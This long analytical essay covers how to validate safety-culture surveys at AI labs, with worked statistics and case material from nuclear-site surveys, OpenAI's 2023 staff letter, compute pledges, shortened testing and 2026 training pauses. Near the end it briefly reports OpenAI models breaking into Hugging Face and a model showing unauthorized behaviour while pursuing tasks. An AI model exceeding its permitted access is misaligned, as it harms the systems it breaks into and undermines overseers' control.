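Thurstone and Chave's scale was meant to measure attitudes towards the church. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that churchgoing was not the criterion, because attendance is only a "crude sociological fact" that should go with the attitude. If churchgoers and other people score alike, that counts heavily against such a scale, but a difference gives it only modest support, since the two groups also differ in age, upbringing and much else.

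They drew their warning about overly strong results from intelligence testing. Test developers first choose items that older children answer better than younger ones, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect because it would measure little except age.

To apply the warning to groups, a researcher needs a standard way to express how far apart they are. The usual one is the standardized mean difference:

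d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation within the groups

Suppose 100 safety staff at a lab average 5.4 out of 7 on questions about how their own team handles safety, and 100 product staff average 4.8. (These figures are invented.) The standard deviations are 1.1 and 1.3, which combine to √[(1.1² + 1.3²) / 2] = 1.20, so d = 0.6 / 1.20 = 0.50. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, d also determines how much they overlap:

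overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)
chance that a random member of group 1 outscores a random member of group 2 = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| d | Overlap | Chance that the safety employee scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 98% |

With a d of 0.5, the product employee would still score higher in about 36 of every 100 random pairs. An attitude that people in both departments hold to different degrees should produce roughly that much overlap. A d of 3 would suggest that the questions describe people's jobs rather than their attitudes, as "My team tests models for dangerous capabilities" does. A correlation of 0.95 between department and score would require a d of about 6, with almost no overlap between the two departments' scores.

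If all 200 people answered independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for d would run from about 0.22 to 0.78. But people on the same team tend to answer alike. In Beus and colleagues' survey of workgroups, 22 per cent of the variance lay between groups. If the 200 people sit in twenty teams of ten, and their teams differ that much, their answers give only about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.22) = 67 independent respondents would. The interval then runs from roughly 0 to 1. With the same number of respondents, a lab would get a more precise estimate by surveying a few people on many teams than by surveying everyone on a few teams.

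### The Brookhaven scale

Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran a series of culture surveys at nuclear and research sites. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* (2000) summarizes one from a nuclear power plant. A general inventory of organizational style gave a profile and factor structure similar to those already published for another plant. However, a specialized safety culture scale did not distinguish between groups within the plant that the researchers would have expected to differ.

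The published abstract does not name the groups, give the sample size or offer an explanation. The sample size matters because a small survey can easily miss a real difference. Researchers need about 64 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true d of 0.5, and about 175 in each for a d of 0.3.

In an earlier Brookhaven survey, *An Organizational Cultural Assessment of Sandia National Laboratories*, Haber and Crouch (1991) analysed answers from 1,398 of 1,765 randomly selected staff. Their questionnaire included a 40-item Safety Scale from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which measured how much staff thought safety helps a person succeed in the organization. Brookhaven also used this scale at two commercial nuclear plants, so it may well be the one that failed in the 2000 study. A separate Hazard Scale measured how dangerous staff thought their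 work was.

| Comparison at Sandia | Safety Scale | Hazard Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | Research scored lower than four others; no other differences | Every division differed from at least one other |
| Units within a division | No differences | Differences within four divisions |
| Employee categories | No differences | Several differences |
| Managers and other staff | Managers higher | No difference |

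The Hazard Scale results show that the sample was large enough to reveal differences between groups and that people were reading the questions. The Safety Scale still showed few. Its highest average came from a miscellaneous division whose staff saw the least danger in their own work and were the least committed to the organization. Because their commitment was so low, goodwill toward the organization is unlikely to explain the high score. But it would also be strange if the people furthest from the hazards had the strongest safety culture at a weapons laboratory.

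The scale may have failed because nobody had settled what a high score meant. Haber and Crouch describe it as measuring how important people think safety is to success. They interpret the average of 5.57 out of 7 as a good *understanding* of safe behaviour, but in their summary they call it *attention* to such behaviour. If the scale mostly measures whether people know the approved answer, an accountant can score as high as an engineer who handles explosives.

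Brookhaven found a similar pattern when it compared two research facilities that were alike in size and mission but had different injury records. According to *Organizational culture, safety culture, and safety performance at research facilities* (2000), the facilities differed reliably in general organizational style, especially among staff who worked on environment, safety and health. Differences between the facilities and among job categories were "more modest and less regular" on the safety scale.

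One can also defend the scale by arguing that departments should not be expected to differ. Safety culture is supposed to be shared, and a plant that trains every department in the same principles might get the same answers from all of them. On that view, the lack of difference is a sign of success. Cooper (2000), in *Towards a model of safety culture*, by contrast, expects subcultures to form around functions, levels and roles. Either position is reasonable, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the scores can interpret any result as support for the scale.

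The scale seems more likely to be at fault than the expectation that the groups would differ, because other parts of the same surveys found clearer differences between groups at Sandia and at the two research facilities. This evidence is not conclusive, since people's jobs largely determine how much danger they face, and group differences are therefore easier to detect with a hazard scale than with a culture scale.

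A safety culture scale can pass this kind of test. Sherry gave one to workers at a large regional railroad, and its scores distinguished workers whom supervisors had noted for safe behaviour from those noted for unsafe behaviour. Cheerfulness could explain some of the difference, because supervisors may overlook the faults of cheerful workers, who may also give more positive answers. Even so, what people did is a better basis for choosing groups than a guess about which department cares more about safety.

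### Three comparisons inside an AI lab

A lab could make the following predictions before it surveys its staff. The predictions assume the lab has already checked that different teams mean the same thing by "safety".

| Groups | Questions about | Expected direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and product teams | The team's own practice | Safety teams higher, by 0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations | Looking for problems is their job |
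| Safety and product teams | The company's decisions | Safety teams lower if leaders often override test results, higher if they rarely do | Safety staff see more of these decisions |
| Staff with and without launch duties | Safety against launch dates | Launch staff lower | They feel the deadline pressure directly |
| Staff with and without launch duties | Training and knowledge of hazards | Little difference | Deadlines have less to do with these |
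| Managers and juniors | The company's decisions | Managers higher | They made the decisions and hear less bad news |

Safety staff may rate the company lower than product staff do, even if they rate their own team higher, because they find out when a model fails a test and are in the room when someone decides to launch it anyway. Suppose the safety staff who gave their own team 5.4 give the company 4.2, while product staff give 4.8 to both. Safety staff are then half a standard deviation higher on their own team and half a standard deviation lower on the company, but both groups average 4.8. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the survey had failed, even though it had detected two differences that make sense.

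Low ratings from safety staff could also mean that worried people apply for safety jobs. A lab can check this by tracking the ratings of employees who transfer from product teams. Ratings that were already low before the move would support this explanation, while ratings that fall a few months afterward probably reflect what employees see in their new jobs.

The comparison by launch duties is perhaps the most useful of the three, because launch staff are expected to differ from other staff on only some questions. Launch staff who are merely overworked would probably give lower ratings on every question. The lab should leave out the people who approve launches, or analyse them separately, since they have their own decisions to defend.

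Comparing managers with staff is a weaker test. Miller and colleagues found that managers in the nuclear industry almost always viewed safety more favorably than their staff did, and Sandia's managers scored higher on the Safety Scale. But they also scored higher on trust, accuracy of communication and commitment to the organization, so a survey that reproduces this gap may show only that managers view their organization more favorably in general.

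AI labs may complicate the prediction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, on the fear that AI could cause human extinction: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An executive could believe both that AI is extremely dangerous and that the company is handling it well, so the survey should ask about fear of AI and confidence in the company separately. If it mixes them, senior staff's fear of AI could cancel out their confidence in the company.

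### Comparing developers without going in a circle

Using the test to compare a company that has a good reputation for safety with one that has a bad reputation can lead to circular reasoning. If the first company scores higher, a researcher might declare the survey valid and later cite it as evidence that this company has the better culture, when the only evidence for that is its reputation. Published company rankings don't help if the people who compiled them relied on the same public impressions.

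Staff know their employer's reputation too. People who joined a company because it was known for safety may keep describing it that way after its leaders no longer deserve that reputation. The survey results would then match the reputation because the reputation had influenced the answers.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing groups by a fact that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the culture. In *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Versus Non-Nuclear Organization*, Haber and Shurberg sorted nine US Department of Energy facilities by their main line of work. The four nuclear facilities averaged higher on the Safety Scale than the other five, as one might expect of places where a mistake can do serious harm. But they also averaged higher on commitment, job satisfaction and all four communication scales, so they may just have been better places to work. Haber and Shurberg ran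 no significance tests because they had formed no hypotheses before collecting the data. They had 7,283 responses, but were comparing only four organizations with five.

There are even fewer frontier developers. A researcher might sort six of them by whether a body outside the product organization can block a launch, and find three in each group. A survey that produced random scores would still rank the expected three highest one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. With only two companies, it would rank them correctly half the time.

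### One researcher's view of two companies

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly compared its staff with those of OpenAI, where he had worked. As Nolan reports, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

This is a reason to expect higher scores at Anthropic on knowledge of hazards, but not on safety culture as a whole. Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly when it came to putting safety ahead of the race, so we can't clearly predict from the testimony which company would be more willing to delay a launch.

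Other evidence supports the Anthropic half of the comparison. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed that people there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. His statement doesn't cover OpenAI, and there is some evidence against Coxon's description of OpenAI's staff. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. However, a chief scientist may not be typical of the staff.

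Coxon does not seem to have had a financial reason to flatter Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and still held equity in OpenAI. This makes his sincerity more credible, but he could still have seen an unrepresentative part of either company. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a pretraining researcher, so he may have known less about how launch or policy teams behaved.

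The timing is also a problem, because Coxon must have left OpenAI by about May, before the company disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Attitudes at OpenAI could have changed a good deal by September. With one observer, researchers cannot separate a difference between the companies from differences between the two teams or periods, or from changes in the observer's own state of mind.

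Many such observers would be more informative, especially if they had moved in both directions. Suppose people who moved from lab B to lab A rate A's culture 1.0 point higher than B's, while people who moved from A to B rate A's 0.4 points lower. If people in both groups mark down the company they left by the same amount, then

true difference + leaving bias = 1.0
true difference − leaving bias = −0.4

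The true difference is 0.3 points in favour of lab A, and the leaving bias is 0.7. Someone who heard only from the first group would have thought the difference was more than three times as large. The calculation fails if people leave one lab over safety and the other for better pay, because the bias would then differ between the labs. It also cannot include someone like Coxon, who left both.

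## Telling safety culture from loyalty and enthusiasm: the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reversed the decision and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days. Such unity is weak evidence of either a strong culture or one in which nobody dares to disagree. The same problem affects any survey in which loyal staff give their employer high marks.

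### Why people signed

Many staff were clearly loyal to Altman and to each other. The Guardian reported that they posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" in large numbers. The letter's signatories also appealed to the company's purpose. They accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" and, in the full text on DailyAI, claimed that OpenAI's work on AI safety and governance "shapes global norms".

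Staff also had money at stake. They were in the middle of selling shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. One person told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" depended on the outcome, as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". The letter's wording was consistent with that, since the signers wrote only that they "may choose to" leave (quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*).

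Others felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech, which also drew on Business Insider. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, signed after staff had pressed him all weekend. Helen Toner, another of those directors, later said that staff believed they had to choose between Altman and the company's destruction, and that few people appreciated "how scared people are to go against Sam". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024) reports Toner's account and a reply from Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the dismissal. Taylor cited an outside law firm's review, which concluded that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

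These explanations have different implications for safety culture. If staff signed out of fear, they would be unlikely to oppose a launch either, so their unity would be a bad sign. Staff who signed because they thought Altman's OpenAI had the best chance of building AI safely were trying to protect safety, rightly or wrongly. If staff signed to protect their equity, the letter is weak evidence about safety culture, unless the same money would also sway them when a test fails just before a launch. If Taylor is right about the dismissal, the signers were not taking a position on safety.

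Whether someone signed the letter did not show what they thought of the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had refused to sign "despite pressure to do so". He agreed that the board should probably resign, but objected that the letter did not demand an independent board. OpenAI fired him the following spring and told staff that he had leaked information. By his account, before he was fired, a lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis. Staff who hear a story like that may treat the next survey as a loyalty test.

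### How little a near-unanimous letter can reveal

With only 23 people not signing, there is hardly any variation for another variable to correlate with. Suppose a researcher had split the staff into a more and a less safety-minded half, and all 23 non-signers turned out to be in the same half. The correlation between signing and safety-mindedness would still be only

√(0.03 / 0.97) = 0.18

in size, and no other arrangement of the names could make it larger.

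The times of the signatures might be more informative than the names. The count was just over 500 earlier on the Monday, so more than 200 people signed later that day, when not signing was already unusual. But some of them may have heard about the letter late.

Bayes' rule gives another way to see the problem. Suppose an outsider thought beforehand that OpenAI was equally likely to have a good or a poor safety culture. If a near-unanimous letter had a 50 per cent chance of appearing under a good culture and a 60 per cent chance under a poor one, the probability of a good culture falls from 50 per cent to

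(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 45 per cent

Someone who swapped the two chances would end at 55 per cent. Either way, the letter should barely change anyone's mind, because equity, loyalty and peer pressure could have led staff to sign it under either kind of culture.

### Why people who like their employer rate everything well

Most employees have never sat in a launch review. When surveyed on whether leaders take test results seriously, they answer from their general impression of those leaders, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. People who have turned down other jobs also have a reason to think well of the one they kept. On the Monday of the letter, for example, the chief executive of Salesforce was offering to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. The people with the worst opinion of a company tend to leave, so the next survey doesn't include them.

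Staff can give favourable answers for financial reasons, without any enthusiasm. Fortune (2024) quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, as saying he signed a non-disparagement agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Aschenbrenner says he gave up close to a million dollars by refusing to sign one. A question about how much staff enjoy their work would not detect this motive.

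Some respondents agree with survey items because they aren't paying attention. When Beus and colleagues first tested their safety climate items online, they added five absurd statements, such as "My supervisor insists that we vandalize company property". They kept only the people who disagreed with at least three of the five, which left 562 of 1,505. The respondents were strangers earning a $10 gift card, so a lab's own staff would probably answer more carefully, but check items like these are easy to add and keep a researcher from mistaking inattention for goodwill.

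Part of the link between safety culture and engagement is real, since a manager who listens to people will probably have happier staff and also hear about more hazards. A lab therefore has to find out how much the culture score adds to what it could learn from an engagement survey alone.

### The published correlations

A lab can't use the surveys of nuclear sites to decide how large a correlation to expect. Neither Morrow and colleagues nor Miller and colleagues measured engagement, and Brookhaven's results for commitment were mixed. Beus and colleagues compared their climate score with a rival climate scale, safety behaviour and incidents, but not with engagement, job satisfaction or commitment.

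Beus and colleagues' figures show how large a correlation can become when both scores come from the same questionnaire. All the correlations below are between workgroup averages.

| Compared with the climate score | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A rival safety climate scale | Same questionnaire | 0.81 |
| The group's safety behaviour | Same questionnaire | 0.80 |
| Incidents in the six months before | Company records | −0.23 |
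| Incidents in the six months after | Company records | −0.18 |
| Injuries in the six months after | Company records | −0.25 |

(The figure for behaviour comes from all three companies in the study, and the others from 64 workgroups at one of them.)

The climate score correlated about as strongly with groups' reports of their own behaviour as with a second measure of climate. The first two rows alone therefore don't show that climate and behaviour are different constructs. Beus and colleagues had not expected the correlation with behaviour to be so high, and attributed it partly to the similar wording of the questions, the shared answer scale and the closeness of the two sets of items in one survey. The same features would inflate a correlation between safety culture and engagement, which is a reason to ask about engagement on another day and with a different answer scale.

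### Correcting for unreliability

Suppose a lab's safety culture and engagement scores correlate 0.70 across sixty teams, and each has a reliability of 0.80. (These figures, and those for the other surveys below, are invented.) Squaring 0.70 suggests that the scores share 49 per cent of their variance, which seems to leave half of the culture score for safety. But some of that half is random error. To estimate how closely the attributes themselves are related, a researcher can run the standard reliability formula in reverse:

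0.70 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.875

The square of 0.875 is 0.77, so only about 23 per cent of the consistent differences between teams in culture scores would be independent of engagement. A lab with this result would have a safety culture survey that measures almost the same thing as an engagement survey.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the reliabilities. If both were 0.95, which is common for an alpha based on many similar statements, it would be 0.74. If both were 0.70, it would be 1.00, and the survey could not distinguish the two attributes at all. For team averages, the correction should use the reliability of the average, not the alpha of individual answers.

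Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With sixty teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an observed 0.70 runs from about 0.54 to 0.81. Dividing by 0.80 gives a range from 0.68 to just over 1, so the lab could not rule out that the two surveys measure exactly the same thing. (A true correlation can't exceed 1. The corrected figure can, because it inherits the sampling error.)

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If staff fill in both questionnaires on the afternoon of a disappointing bonus announcement, their mood lowers both scores and makes the observed correlation too high. Dividing it by 0.80 then makes the overestimate larger.

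### Holding engagement constant

A culture score that correlates highly with engagement may still be useful, because the part that is independent of engagement might be the part that predicts conduct. Partial correlation tests this by estimating how closely the culture score and conduct are related among teams with the same level of engagement.

Suppose safety culture correlates 0.40 with reporting, measured as the share of known safety problems that a team raised itself. Culture correlates 0.70 with engagement, and engagement correlates 0.45 with reporting. The partial correlation of culture with reporting is

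[0.40 − (0.70 × 0.45)] / √[(1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.45²)] = 0.085 / 0.638 = 0.13

Most of the original correlation of 0.40 disappears. The table compares this survey, P, with a survey, Q, that has the same correlation with reporting but a weaker one with engagement.

| | Survey P | Survey Q |
|---|---|---|
| Culture with reporting | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Culture with engagement | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Engagement with reporting | 0.45 | 0.20 |
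| Culture with reporting, at equal engagement | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Engagement with reporting, at equal culture | 0.26 | 0.05 |

A lab using survey P could predict reporting better from its ordinary engagement survey than from the culture score, which would add little. With survey Q, nearly all the predictive power comes from the culture score. Publishing only the top row would make the two surveys look equally good.

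Survey P's partial correlation of 0.13 may even be too high, because an imperfect measure of engagement removes only part of engagement's influence. If the lab first corrects the culture and engagement scores for reliabilities of 0.80, the partial correlation falls to about 0.02. But sixty teams are too few for a precise estimate, and the confidence interval around 0.13 runs from about −0.13 to 0.38. Detecting a true partial correlation of that size four times out of five would take about 440 teams.

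A low partial correlation could also have a more favourable explanation. A good safety culture may make people proud of their work, and that pride may lead them to report problems. Holding engagement constant would then remove a real effect of culture along with any halo effect. To test this, the lab could look for a case in which engagement rose for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a general pay rise. If culture scores also rose, goodwill is inflating them. If they didn't change, it becomes more plausible that culture affects engagement and not the reverse.

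### Belief in the mission

Enthusiasm for an AI developer's mission is harder to separate from safety culture than ordinary job satisfaction is, because the mission is partly about safety. Many people at these companies accept some version of the argument that the safest course is for their company to build extremely capable AI first. They reason that someone will build it soon, that their company is more careful than its rivals, and that the company in the lead can set standards for the industry and take time to work on safety.

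The argument could be right, depending on how rivals behave and whether the leader would use its advantage to slow down. But it complicates a survey, because an employee who believes it can sincerely give "We put safety first" a 7 while cutting a test short to keep ahead. The employee is also assuming that the company is more careful than its rivals, which is one of the things a culture measure is supposed to test.

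People can be enthusiastic about their work without being cautious. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the company was "really excited about building A.G.I." and was "recklessly racing to be the first there". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do anything a human can.) His one specific complaint in the article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denies. The quotation is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but a survey has to be able to detect the combination of enthusiasm and recklessness it describes.

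A lab could include items on which a believer in the mission and a careful colleague should give different answers. These examples are untested.

| Item | Believer on a team that cuts corners | Sceptic on a careful team |
|---|---|---|
| The world is safer if we build the most capable AI before our rivals do | Agrees | Disagrees |
| This company puts safety first | Agrees | Unsure |
| My team would finish its dangerous-capability tests even if a rival launched first | Disagrees | Agrees |
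| In the past six months, my team shortened a safety test to save time | Yes | No |

If the general statement in the second row correlates 0.60 with the item about rivals and 0.15 with the item about finishing tests, it mostly measures belief in the company. The lab should then drop it from the culture score or report it separately. The test also needs believers on careful teams and sceptics on careless ones, because without them the lab could not tell the two attitudes apart.

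An experiment could measure the effect of loyalty directly. Staff would all read the same account of a company that launches a model with one safety test unfinished, then rate how responsible the decision was from 1 to 7. A random half would be told the company is their own, and the rest that it is an unnamed competitor. If each half had 270 people, and the average rating was 5.6 for their own company and 4.4 for the competitor, then naming the employer raised the rating by 1.2 points, give or take about 0.2. The account has to include all the relevant facts, since staff might otherwise assume, perhaps correctly, that their own company had safeguards the competitor lacked.

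### Anthropic's survey of expectations

Excitement about AI could also affect the answers. Anthropic has measured something close to this. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and American adults largely the same questions. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), puts the samples at 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, polled in August 2026.

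| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% of adults |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28%, among adults with jobs |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

Such expectations should correlate only weakly with a safety culture score, say between −0.20 and 0.20. Someone who expects very fast progress might want to hurry to avoid falling behind, or might insist on more testing because the next model will be more dangerous. There is no good reason to think either reaction is much more common on teams that handle safety well. If the correlation were 0.50, the survey would probably be picking up general excitement about AI.

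These questions mainly measure how fast people expect AI to advance, so "optimism" is a loose name for them. Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. An employee can expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and dread the consequences. A lab should therefore add a question about whether advanced AI will turn out well, and separately predict how the answers will correlate with the culture score. That correlation could reasonably be somewhat higher, because this kind of hope is closer to belief in the mission.

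The question about a Nobel-level discovery separates Anthropic's staff from the public very well, but it hardly separates staff from one another, because 91 per cent gave the same answer. Like signatures on the OpenAI letter, their answers would correlate weakly with almost anything, and a researcher could mistake that for discriminant validity. The question about working hours is better because staff can give any figure from 0 to 100.

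Sacher and colleagues were studying the economy, not safety culture, so the correlation is still unknown, but it would be easy to obtain. With 1,334 respondents, even a correlation of 0.06 would be statistically significant, so the lab should judge the result by its size. If Anthropic put two or three of the questions into its next culture survey, it would also not have to match one set of staff answers to another, which could identify people.

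## Safety budgets, testing time and launch delays as predicted correlates

Staff can praise their employer's safety in a survey without giving anything up, but safety testing takes people and computing power that a lab could use to build its next model, and a delayed launch can send customers to a rival. Where safety culture is strong, safety work should still get these resources, and a serious test result should be able to delay a launch even when that is expensive. If a culture survey works, teams where this happens should have higher scores.

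Costly choices are better evidence than statements because a careless company has less reason to imitate them. The table applies Bayes' rule, as with the OpenAI staff letter, to an outsider who at first gives a company a 50 per cent chance of having a good safety culture. (The chances are invented.)

| What the company does | Chance if the culture is good | Chance if it is poor | Outsider's new estimate that it is good |
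|---|---|---|---|
| Announces that safety comes first | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Delays a launch at a heavy net cost | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Delays a launch and gains from it overall | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The cost has to be a net one:

net cost = sales and lead lost − gains in publicity, hiring and official goodwill

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the record mixed because Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into its decision.

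### The superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources familiar with the team's work who said it never got the computing power it was promised. Quartz reports that leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its budget never came close to 20 per cent. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz.

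By then the team no longer existed. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI was folding the team into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the complaint has a named source as well as anonymous ones.

How badly OpenAI fell short depends on how one reads the pledge. If it meant to spread the computing power evenly over 48 months, the team's share after ten months would have been

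20% × 10 / 48 = 4.2%

of the secured total. A budget far below 20 per cent in May 2024 is compatible with that reading, but repeated refusals are harder to reconcile with it. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If capacity doubled every year, the whole promised amount would equal just 2.5 per cent of capacity three years later.

The most natural defence is that chips were scarce and every team went short. A lab could check this by comparing the share of requests its leaders granted to safety teams and to other research teams. If both got about 40 per cent of what they asked for, scarcity would be enough to explain the shortfall. OpenAI has published no such figures. In Quartz's account, the team also received much less of the regular computing budget, which suggests that the shortage was not equally shared.

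The pledge is evidence about OpenAI's leaders more than about the team. A team whose requests are refused may still have an excellent safety culture, so a low budget should lower a team's score only if the team controls its budget.

### Reports of shorter testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

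Automation could well explain much of the change, since a computer can repeat overnight tests that once took people weeks. But it can't explain all of it. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, and automated tests don't cover problems that nobody has thought of. A small update to a familiar model also needs less testing than a system with many new capabilities.

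A rough way to allow for novelty is to divide testing time by the gain in capability, measured on a fixed set of hard tasks. (These releases are invented.)

| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of testing | 180 | 30 | 7 |
| Gain in capability, in points | 60 | 20 | 1 |
| Days per point | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

Release 3's testers had the most time relative to how much was new, even though they had the fewest days. Release 2 is the one that warrants questions about whether testing was rushed.

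A weakness of the ratio is that even a one-point gain may give a model the ability to break into a bank. When a model is close to a danger threshold for a hazard, the lab should compare the testing with what that hazard requires and ignore the average gain.

To allow for automation, a lab can measure testing by the number of hazards covered and the hours people spent investigating the results, rather than by days. Suppose the tests for an old model covered 10 hazards and took 2,000 hours of human investigation, while those for a new one cover 25 and take 1,800. The calendar time may have fallen from months to days without any loss of care. If the human hours fell to 100, OpenAI's reply would be much less reassuring.

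### Counting safety staff

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated in March that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside investment in more powerful systems.

A large airliner seats perhaps 300 people. By November, Anthropic alone had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Unless those moves greatly increased the industry's total, the airliner comparison and Anthropic's figures are probably based on different definitions of safety work.

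The definition of safety staff can affect a company's reported safety share more than any real difference between companies. A lab with 4,000 employees might have 120 who study alignment or test for dangerous capabilities, 280 who work on security and 400 who moderate content. Its safety share is 3 per cent if only the first group counts, 10 per cent if security is included and 20 per cent if content moderation is included too. A company that expects outsiders to rank it has a reason to prefer the highest figure. Security is especially hard to classify because securing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) protects both the public and the lab's most valuable property.

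Company size also complicates the comparison. A raw count favours big companies, but a percentage can be unfair to them, because testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons takes about as many specialists at a company of 8,000 people as at one of 1,000. It would be better to count hours by task, keep the categories separate and compare projects of similar risk.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

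On August 8, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on a model called Astra and delayed its wider release. Ten days later, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest deployment models. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

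OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the training pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to slow down if a model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). The pause may therefore show that OpenAI follows its own rules, but it is weaker evidence that staff would have stopped without a rule requiring it. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, and obeying a rule means less if the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

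In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) relays sceptics' suspicions that OpenAI's training pause was marketing, or cover for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can hardly tell these apart from a real safety pause. Investors were reportedly disappointed that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown by only 18 per cent, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Their disappointment doesn't settle the question, because it made a delay more painful but also gave the company a reason to want a respectable excuse for slow progress.

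According to the same report, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) that it monitors. OpenAI's superalignment pledge was also for 20 per cent, but of a much larger amount of computing power. If the monitored work took up a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use about another 2 per cent.

In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. On September 28 it said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns its researchers had voiced. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

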